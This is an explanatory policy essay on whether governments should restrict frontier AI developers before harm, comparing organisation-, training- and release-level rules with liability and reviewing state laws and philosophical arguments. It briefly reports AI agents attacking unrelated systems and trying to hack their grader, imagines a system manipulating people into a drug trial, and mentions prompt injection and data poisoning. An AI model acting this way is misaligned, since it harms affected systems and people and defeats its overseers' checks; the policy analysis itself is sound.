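# Restricting advanced AI developers before harm occurs: organisations or training runs?

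## What can be restricted before an AI developer has caused harm?

A pre-emptive restriction is a legal limit that a government places on an AI developer before the developer has caused the harm in question. Governments already restrict other industries this way. A drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine, and the operator of a nuclear power station needs a licence for the site. In AI, the debate is about frontier developers, the organisations that build models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten. The worry is that their models may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI research without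 human oversight.

A government that wants to act before harm occurs has to choose whether to restrict the company, the training of a model, or the finished model. The choice depends on how developers build the model.

### How a model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning training data, much of it from the internet. Next, in pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside its network) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Proposals for regulation often use two measurements of this work. Training compute is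 the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better.

Much of the second stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss reflects none of this later learning. Developers typically alternate between training and testing, including tests for dangerous capabilities, until the model meets their specification.

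The developer then connects the model to other software, such as filters for harmful requests and tools for browsing the web, and puts it to use. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model within the organisation, before or without public release. It matters because the people using the model are themselves AI developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported that AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and that outsiders cannot see what happens inside the laboratories. Release gives outsiders access to the model. The developer can still change or withdraw it if the weights stay on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download.

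A legislature can require notice or approval before a training run starts, when officials have little more than the plan, the data and the expected compute to go on. It can require tests during training, before staff start using the model, or before the public does. After release, it can require monitoring and incident reports. Officials have less to go on when they act early, since, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training. But a rule that applies only at release comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights or if staff have already used the model in a risky way.

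### Three levels of restriction, and two alternatives

An organisation-level restriction applies to a developer because of its spending, revenue or record, and can cover everything it does, including hiring, computer security and research that never becomes a product. A training-level restriction forbids, caps or requires approval for particular training runs, training methods or research. A release-level restriction stops or limits access to a model that already exists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that included a release-level restriction and a general duty on AI companies.

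The main alternative to restricting developers in advance is liability, where someone who suffers harm sues and a court makes the developer pay. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) regard liability as partly preventive, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. But liability does not legally prevent a training run or a release. They consider advance restrictions most valuable where harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy. Such restrictions require lawmakers to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they may forbid too much.

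A duty can be preventive even if the penalty for breaching it comes afterwards. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or departs from its own safety framework. The attorney general can sue over a departure from the framework without showing that it caused harm.

Rules on how AI is used are often preventive too, but they address whoever applies the model. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots and several cities' bans on police use of facial recognition. Such rules suit a harm that comes from one known application, but they do little about a model that tends to deceive its users, who have few ways to detect a flaw that arose in training.

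### Trigger and obligation

A rule has a trigger and an obligation, which public debate often conflates. The trigger is the fact that brings someone under the rule, such as a level of annual spending or a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which the rule applies). The obligation is what the rule then requires or forbids. The two can differ in kind, as in the following examples, which adapt possibilities that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise.

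| | Obligation covers the whole organisation | Obligation covers particular models |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger is a fact about the organisation** | A developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. | The same developer must publish, for each model it offers the public, a current account of how the model should behave. |
| **Trigger is a training run** | A developer that has trained any model with 10^26 operations must guard its research secrets and watch for sabotage by insiders. | A developer must disclose the risks and safeguards of each model above 10^26 operations when it releases that model. |

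A statute can therefore use a compute threshold without limiting training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Its two main duties would have required developers to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million, but neither capped the size of a training run. Conversely, a law could apply to companies based on their spending but restrict training by making them ask permission for every large run.

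Legislators could also have duties begin when tests reveal a dangerous capability. This would target the danger most directly, but it would give developers a reason not to test for such capabilities, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of it.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Obligations also differ in severity. Disclosure rules are mild, since the developer can carry on as before but has to tell the government or the public what it is doing. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI rules early in the debate, described a registry in which developers would record a model's training compute, key facts about its data and design, its test results and the security around it. They thought the registry was ready to enact, but that mandatory safety tests and licences to train were premature because the field had no settled practice for officials to enforce.

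A duty of care goes further by obliging the developer to take reasonable steps against harm, though it leaves the choice of steps largely to the developer. In the version that senators were debating in September 2026, the commerce secretary could ask for proof that a company was taking these steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

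The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2026, would require outside audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer oversight by outside evaluators who would stay in the company and have access like an employee's, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors in banks.

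A licence requires a developer to get official approval before it starts, whereas the measures described so far let it proceed unless somebody stops it. Nuclear regulation, the usual example of how demanding licensing can become, involves a licence for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. Suspension halts a previously lawful activity for a fixed time or until the developer has met some condition. Prohibition has no set end date and no condition the developer can meet to lift it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

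The order is only rough. A ban on one obscure training method may burden a developer less than twice-yearly audits of everything it does. The level of a restriction also doesn't determine its severity, since a government can demand a one-page notice about a training run or suspend an entire company.

### One developer under each rule

Larch, an invented company, spent $1.5 billion on AI research last year. In March it will begin pretraining a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations in all. Reinforcement learning and testing will take up the early summer. In August its engineers will start using the model to write code for the next one, and the public will get access in October.

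If liability is the only rule, Larch doesn't have to file anything or get anyone's permission. Suppose that in December a customer uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital can sue, and the court will have to decide what reasonable care meant for a general-purpose model and how much of the damage the customer caused. A rule that restricts uses, such as the Illinois ban on therapy chatbots, applies to Larch only if it offers therapy itself. Otherwise, a firm that builds a therapy product on Larch's model has to comply.

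An organisation-level law with a threshold of $1 billion in annual spending covers Larch from 1 January because of its spending last year. Larch must have its risk officer and security procedures in place before the March training run starts. These duties still apply in August, when no outsider has yet seen the model, and would apply even if Larch abandoned it. If the law instead takes effect when a company completes a training run above 10^26 operations, and Larch has never trained so large a model, it has no duties in January. They begin when Larch finishes training the new model, and then also cover everything else the company does, including its older and smaller models.

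Under a training-level cap of 10^26 operations, Larch must cut its planned run by two thirds. Under an approval rule, it must apply well before March and wait for an answer, and it might have to apply again if it changed its method halfway through. A ban on AI research without human oversight would not affect the March run, but from August it would require Larch to keep its engineers in charge of what the model does to its successor.

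A release-level rule does not restrict Larch until October, though Larch might have to hand over its test results in September. The government could then forbid the release or allow it only to selected customers. Unless the rule also covers internal deployment, the engineers keep using the blocked model every day. If Larch publishes the weights in October, an order in November cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

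### Why the question is live in late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, chiefly because it was becoming able to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would combine risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

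Kaplan discusses a November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to adopt common limits on training, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not pass each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This would be a training-level restriction, but a voluntary one without legal force.

Congress had not settled the matter either. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bipartisan safety bill was gathering support in early September, but in mid-September Stanciuc found three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. Meanwhile, the federal government restricted some developers and models during 2026 without a new statute.

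Some people who want limits on AI development don't want the companies to design them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that Amodei was proposing the pace while running the company that was ahead. The evidence also presents a difficulty, because Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. His case for acting rests on what a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, might do six to twelve months later.

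## Can it be right to restrict a developer that has harmed nobody?

A government that responded to the Hugging Face incident would be restricting companies over harm that may never occur. Liberal political thought begins with a presumption against such interference. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle can justify restricting someone who has not yet hurt anybody. Mill wrote that a case is no longer a matter of liberty when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to a person or the public.

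Mill thought, for example, that the state could make sellers of poison record who bought it, but he opposed a ban because poison also has innocent uses. He warned that officials can abuse a power to prevent crime more easily than a power to punish it, since almost any freedom makes some offence easier to commit. A company that trains a frontier model may endanger other people, so it cannot claim the protection Mill gave to those who endanger only themselves. But Mill did not explain how likely or how well understood a risk must be to count as definite.

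Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave a modern version of the presumption of liberty in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models without permission, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. Anyone who wants a restriction should have to make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm. His reason is that progress comes from trial and error, so a policy based on worst-case scenarios also prevents the best ones. He allows advance restrictions on harms that are probable, immediate and catastrophic, so much of his disagreement with supporters of AI limits is about whether AI fits that exception.

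*Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. Howell argues that testers of a new medicine know who might suffer and roughly what to look for, but that nobody has a comparable list for AI. A rule written in advance may so block something useful or guard against a harm that would never have occurred. She cites the old rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of every motor car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, but cars were easier to control, and pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car. Howell adds that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI after harm occurs, and that developers have their own reasons not to release something harmful.

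### When may a state forbid a mere risk?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took up the question that Mill left open. He pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. A society could let people cross boundaries if they paid full compensation afterwards, which is roughly how liability works. Nozick argues against relying on this because money may not make up for some injuries, and people who take risks may be unable to afford the compensation. He adds that this system would also cause fear. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he might break the neighbour's arm next month and will pay $2,000 if he does. The neighbour will spend the month in dread, even if $2,000 would fully make up for a broken arm. Everyone else who hears that such assaults are allowed will also worry, without being compensated.

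Banning every act that might violate someone's rights would rule out mining, railways and much of ordinary life. One alternative is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act that scores above a fixed threshold. Nozick found no principled way to set that threshold. In the natural-rights tradition he was defending, even stealing a pin violates someone's rights, and a threshold low enough to forbid that would also forbid acts with almost any chance of causing serious injury.

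That left Nozick with three options for a risky act. The state can forbid it, allow it if the person pays everyone exposed to the risk, or allow it if the person pays only those actually harmed. Paying everyone exposed seemed fairest to him but too cumbersome to work. Paying only those harmed works unless the person who caused the harm has neither money nor insurance. Nozick saw good reasons both to allow and to forbid uninsured risks. A society that forbade them all would hardly be free, and a driver with epilepsy might never hurt anyone. But if that driver crashed and could not pay, the victims would bear the losses from a risk the state had let the driver take.

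He answered that people may forbid a dangerous act for their own safety, but must compensate anyone the ban leaves at a disadvantage compared with normal life. The driver with epilepsy might receive the cost of taxis. Neighbours may also stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very dangerous process, but they would owe him nothing, because he still has other profitable ways to run his business and so is no worse placed than anyone else.

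A frontier training run looks more like the dangerous factory than like driving a car. Very few organisations do it, and most of them could sell something else, including weaker models. If this comparison holds, even a libertarian could accept a ban on a sufficiently dangerous run without compensation. But the comparison depends on how one describes the activity, a weakness that Nozick acknowledged in his own account. If the activity is "writing software", thousands of firms do it, and banning a few of them resembles banning the driver. The breadth of the restriction also matters. A company that has to give up one training method can continue its other work, whereas suspension could end a company that only builds frontier models. Nozick thought that someone who loses their only way of earning a living should perhaps receive compensation.

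Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argues that Nozick's treatment of risky but non-aggressive acts is radically mistaken. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's attempt to reconcile even a minimal state with natural rights fails at every step. If Warren is right, Nozick's theory cannot justify a government in stopping a training run or in closing the dangerous factory, so its failure gives AI developers no special protection.

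Nozick was much stricter about restraining people themselves. He suggested that a state which detained people because they might commit crimes would have to make the detention centre so attractive that others tried to get in, and he saw little if any room for legitimate restraint of this kind. The criminal-law scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner are less absolute in *Preventive Justice* (2014), their study of measures such as preventive detention and court orders against suspected terrorists. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from serious harm, but argue that a state which regards people as responsible agents has to presume they are harmless, because anyone may still decide not to offend. They therefore want the state to coerce people in advance only when this is necessary to avert serious harm, and to use the least restrictive measure that will work. They also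 want the burden to be proportionate to the danger, and the person to be able to contest the measure.

These limits apply only partly to companies. Nobody can imprison a company, and a rule that makes every large developer test its models implies nothing about anyone's character. An order that suspends one developer because officials distrust its managers is closer to the cases in *Preventive Justice*, and singling out firms raises separate problems of fairness. A ban on research also restricts researchers' freedom. But the requirement to use the least restrictive measure applies fully to companies, so a government should not forbid a training run if it can remove the danger by requiring a test.

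### Would the threat of a lawsuit be enough?

If liability alone made developers careful enough, the least restrictive course would be to let them proceed and let victims sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when to expect liability to be enough, comparing it with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to run.

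When a firm knows more than its regulator, liability is generally better than regulation because it lets the firm choose its precautions, whereas a regulator may demand the wrong ones. AI developers do know more about their models than officials do. Weil accepts this in *Your AI Breaks It?*, even though he considers frontier AI as abnormally dangerous as blasting with dynamite.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit for harm it causes is a reason to favour regulation. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in an article on what he calls algorithmic black swans, argues that AI developers have little incentive to install adequate safeguards against harms spread thinly across society, because they do not bear the cost of those harms. Weil describes a case in which the chain of causes is too long for the victim to plausibly sue the laboratory that started it. The laboratory publishes details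 that help its rivals catch up, the leaders rush out careless products in response, and one of those products injures someone.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, showed this in a simple model in which a regulator has to check firms whether or not they cause harm, whereas a court examines only those that do. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, published by the National Academy of Engineering in 1994, concludes that lawsuits may work better than regulation for very improbable events. This cost advantage is small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have few developers to inspect.

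Firms' limited ability to pay for harm is the clearest reason for regulation. Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm treats any bill larger than its assets as if it equalled them, because it cannot lose more than it owns. His example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $50 billion. Its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance.

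| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected harm to society** | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | 0.5% of $1 trillion = $5 billion | $5 billion |
| **Expected damages the firm pays** | 1% of $50 billion = $0.5 billion | 0.5% of $50 billion = $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

The precaution is worth $3 billion more to society than it costs. The firm would lose $1.75 billion by buying it, so a firm that considers only its finances will not buy it.

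This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The precaution would then pay for itself only if the developer had about $400 billion in assets. Negligence works better because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Taking the precaution would remove the developer's whole 1% chance of having to pay, so $200 billion in assets would be enough. Shavell proved more generally that a shortage of assets weakens negligence less than it weakens strict liability. But a court must also be willing to call the missing precaution negligent. Weil expects American courts to ask only whether the developer carried out the usual tests and safeguards, not whether it was reasonable to train such a model at all.

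The problem is smaller for the richest companies. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a market value above $1 trillion and could in theory pay the full damages. But its shares would probably fall sharply after such a disaster, and the law does not automatically make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Some harms would also exceed any company's assets, and Weil notes that nobody could sue over human extinction.

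Before turning to regulation, a government could try to repair liability by making the developer insure against the full $1 trillion of harm. The insurer would charge about $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would have reason to spend $2 billion on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer takes it. Shavell warns that if the insurer cannot check, insurance may make matters worse, because the premium stays the same and the developer no longer stands to lose its own $50 billion. Weil also expects the largest AI disasters to cause more harm than any plausible policy would cover. Requiring developers to own $1 trillion would be cruder than requiring insurance, because it would exclude firms that were willing to pay the $10 billion of expected harm.

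Weil proposes punitive damages (payments beyond compensation for the victims' losses) for near misses, accidents that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that struggles to find volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. Under his proposal, the court would make the company pay for the harm and for the risk that a system that would deceive people might have done something far worse.

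The proposal depends on how often near misses happen. By Weil's arithmetic, the $50 billion developer would face the full expected cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe only if there were at least 20 near misses for each catastrophe and each near miss could cost the firm everything it had. If near misses prove rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval, as the United States does for medicines. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI systems sometimes give a warning. But it caused so little damage that a court would have had little basis for a punitive award, and a system that behaved well until it could do great damage would give no warning.

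Regulation can require the precaution however little the firm owns but, as Shavell also pointed out, it does not make the firm pay for the risk that remains. Suppose the developer spends $2 billion on the precaution and the model will earn it $3 billion. After $0.25 billion in expected damages, it still makes a profit of $0.75 billion, so it goes ahead. If nobody else benefits, society gains $3 billion at a cost of $7 billion, made up of the $2 billion precaution and $5 billion in remaining expected harm. A duty to be careful therefore cannot settle whether a training run should happen at all. The government must also be able to refuse the run or charge the developer for the remaining risk.

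But stopping the same model would be a mistake if it were also worth $20 billion to its users. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from activities like this one, whose value to society exceeds the firm's profit. When courts make errors, firms cannot predict what they will have to pay, and some abandon useful projects. A safety standard set in advance can encourage such projects if meeting it reduces or removes liability. This suggests that advance rules do not always slow innovation.

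Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that combining them generally works best. But for major hazards to health and the environment, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* favours direct regulation. An AI catastrophe would belong in that category if developers could not pay for the harm and victims could not trace it to them.

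### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The example used a probability of 1%, but there is no agreed figure for a real AI catastrophe. Supporters of the precautionary principle think that governments should sometimes act without one. Governments adopted a mild form of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Howell describes a stronger form, under which society allows a new technology only if it is guaranteed to do no harm, or if limits keep the harm below a set level.

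The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Applied to AI, it would forbid a developer to release a model that might help someone make a weapon, but it would also forbid the government to block that model, since patients might die for lack of a drug the model would have helped to find. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to favour caution only because people notice some dangers, often new or vivid ones, and overlook others.

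Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, a government should give special weight to the worst outcome and try to rule it out, while still considering the downsides of doing so. Kolt similarly proposes that officials weighing the costs and benefits of an AI rule give worst-case outcomes more weight than usual. The case for restriction is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. A government that delays a model for a year can reverse its decision and recover many of the benefits later, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading.

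Even the narrow principle gives clear advice only if the risk of catastrophe comes mainly from restricting AI or mainly from leaving it alone. Delay also does irreversible harm, since people who die waiting for a treatment do not benefit when it arrives. Some opponents of restriction also fear that it would weaken the United States in its competition with China. For anyone who regards that outcome as a catastrophe, Sunstein's original problem returns, because the principle forbids both restricting AI and leaving it alone.

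Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI extinction risk. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that the two together prevent states from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

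Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Its legal status is also disputed. In a 1998 case about hormone-treated beef, the United States denied that the principle was part of international law, and the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to rule on the question. If Druzin and colleagues' argument succeeds, a government has to justify inaction as much as intervention, but it would still have to choose an instrument.

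### Which facts would settle it?

The case for restriction depends on a catastrophe being likely enough, but a regulator may not have to know exactly how likely. In the $1 trillion example, the $2 billion precaution is worth its cost to society whenever the original risk is above 0.4%. If the harm would be $10 trillion, that threshold falls to 0.04%.

Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists have no consensus on the probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it measures their opinions about what could happen, not how often it does. Howell relies instead on experience. Stanford researchers counted 123 cases of AI causing harm in 2023, a tiny share of all the times people used it. But a count of ordinary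 accidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, and this one predates the models behind the Hugging Face incident by about three years.

The example also assumes a known precaution that would halve the risk. Howell doubts that officials can design safeguards against harms nobody has identified yet. Weil takes the danger far more seriously, but he too thinks that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could make frontier AI safe. If they are right, a government cannot halve the risk for $2 billion. It would have to weigh the danger against the cost of delaying or forbidding the model, which could be many times higher. Amodei and others who propose audits and embedded evaluators therefore need evidence both that the danger is real and that these measures would reduce it.

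## How does restricting the organisation work?

A law that requires audits or embedded evaluators has to define which companies must accept them. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want such laws to cover companies rather than models, offer sample wording. They define a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending counts only if it goes towards models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. The law would not apply to an insurer that built a system only to process claims, however much the system cost.

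If planned spending counts, the rules cover a new company in the year of its first big training run rather than the year after. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need less revision than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training can also understand a budget more easily than a training method. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets the government's few AI specialists concentrate on frontier developers.

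The test would still cause disputes near the threshold. General-purpose AI research isn't a standard line in company accounts, and a company could contest both the purpose of a project and what it "plans" to spend. A company that spends several billion dollars a year on such research would find it hard to deny that the test covers it.

The case for supervising the company rests on a comparison between medicines and banking. American law approves drugs one at a time, and a drug's maker can rarely make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. A bank's product can suddenly become risky if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. Attackers keep finding new ways to bypass a model's safeguards, hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent will read, or plant harmful material in training data, so a model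 stays safe only if its developer keeps monitoring and repairing it. The banking comparison fits a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but a model whose weights anyone can download is more like a drug that has left the factory.

### What a rule about models would miss

Some dangers don't come from a model. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, discovers a training method that makes powerful models far cheaper, and a foreign government steals it before Larch has used it. A rule about models doesn't apply, because no model exists yet. Nor does it apply if Larch fails to vet a new employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems, or if its managers quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. To list the algorithms that need guarding, a legislature would have to describe discoveries nobody has made yet, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the description might itself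 reveal secrets.

A legal threshold based on training compute also misses small models working together. Developers can divide a complex task among dozens or hundreds of AI agents, each running on a model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model. A swarm of agents did damage in the Hugging Face incident, but that doesn't show that small models could have done the same.

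Their remaining example is internal deployment. A developer might use its best model to trade on the financial markets, where the risk would depend partly on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software involved. Or it might own two models, a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about biological weapons. Neither would be very dangerous alone, but the agent could consult the weaker model, and testing each model separately would miss this risk.

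This last argument is weaker than the one about theft. A rule about models can require a developer to assess a large model before its own staff use it, and the assessment could include the tools and other models that staff will connect to it. But such a rule cannot protect an algorithm or expose a saboteur. Security is therefore the strongest reason for restricting the organisation. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan say it is not obvious whether or how the law should regulate security practices, but they claim that a law built around models could not address the question.

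### How demanding could the duties be?

Under milder restrictions, a developer would report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or using, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or substantially increase the risk of severe harm.

A law that requires periodic reports from the company doesn't have to define when an altered model counts as new. A law that requires a disclosure for each new model does, because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. A broad definition would require paperwork for every small change, and a narrow one might miss an important change.

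A stricter law could make a developer write procedures for handling new risks and set up an internal structure to enforce them. It could also require an independent auditor to take part in any decision that the developer's own procedures, or those of its competitors, treat as especially risky. The strictest option is supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power stations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse none of these levels. They write that they might disagree with each other about the right one, since it depends on how large the risks are, how far the United States leads its authoritarian rivals and how competent its officials would be. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want only a regular report, so a case for suspending or licensing developers needs a further argument about the size of the danger.

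### Whom do the state laws cover?

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, each combining a fact about training with a fact about the company. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act, which the state later overhauled. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

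Each law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) specifies that this means revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of the developer's affiliates. Skadden adds that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, which Davis Wright Tremaine does not mention.

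The Illinois duties, modelled largely on the other two laws, are mostly about openness. Developers must publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Illinois alone requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this duty begins on 1 January 2028. The catastrophic risks covered by the Illinois act include those from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from releasing it. So although a large training run can bring a company under the law, the company's duties extend well beyond that run.

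None of this limits what a developer may train or release. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that no enacted law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI wrote this after Illinois passed its act, so the criticism applies to the audits too. A developer that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it may therefore have little to fear from these laws. ARI also says that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has backed away from its own safety commitments or worked around them. If so, requiring developers to follow their published plans has some value, but they can still rewrite those plans.

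According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As that number grows, the revenue threshold will limit the heavier duties to the bigger companies.

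Revenue is an odd measure of danger, however. A laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, yet it may be training the world's most capable model for its own use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. Under the state laws, it would count as a frontier developer if its model were large enough, but it would escape the heavier duties while it had no revenue.

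### Could a company split itself up?

The simplest way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the spending. Larch could split its $1.5 billion of research among three subsidiaries that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this manoeuvre. A court can "pierce the corporate veil", holding owners responsible for a company when its separate existence is a sham. Bankruptcy courts sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat several firms as a single employer if they run as one enterprise. Banking law uses common-control tests to determine who really controls a company. For example, owning 25% of a class of a bank's voting shares counts as control.

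Under a common-control test, Larch's three subsidiaries would count as one developer with a budget of $1.5 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tests to work even better in AI than elsewhere, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that it would be obvious if one suddenly split up. The state laws already address such splits by adding affiliates' revenue together.

Companies that cooperate without common ownership are harder to cover. Three independent laboratories could each spend $400 million on a joint model, and no control test would add their spending together. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer in their conclusion to related companies "acting in concert", but their sample wording has no provision for such companies. A legislature would have to add one that distinguishes a joint training project from ordinary scientific collaboration.

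### Small developers and large bystanders

California's governor asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises against what it calls generic developer-level thresholds. Small organisations can build influential and possibly dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as number of employees. A threshold based on the size of the whole business may also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

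How far these objections reach depends on which fact the law uses, as three invented companies show.

| | Spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Has revenue over $500 million | Meets the state laws' combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larch:** $1.5 billion of AI research, $400 million in revenue, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Yes, but without the heavier duties |
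| **A supermarket chain:** $100 million of AI research, $50 billion in revenue, only small models | No | Yes | No |
| **A small laboratory:** $80 million of AI research, $20 million in revenue, a very capable model trained with 10^25 operations | No | No | No |

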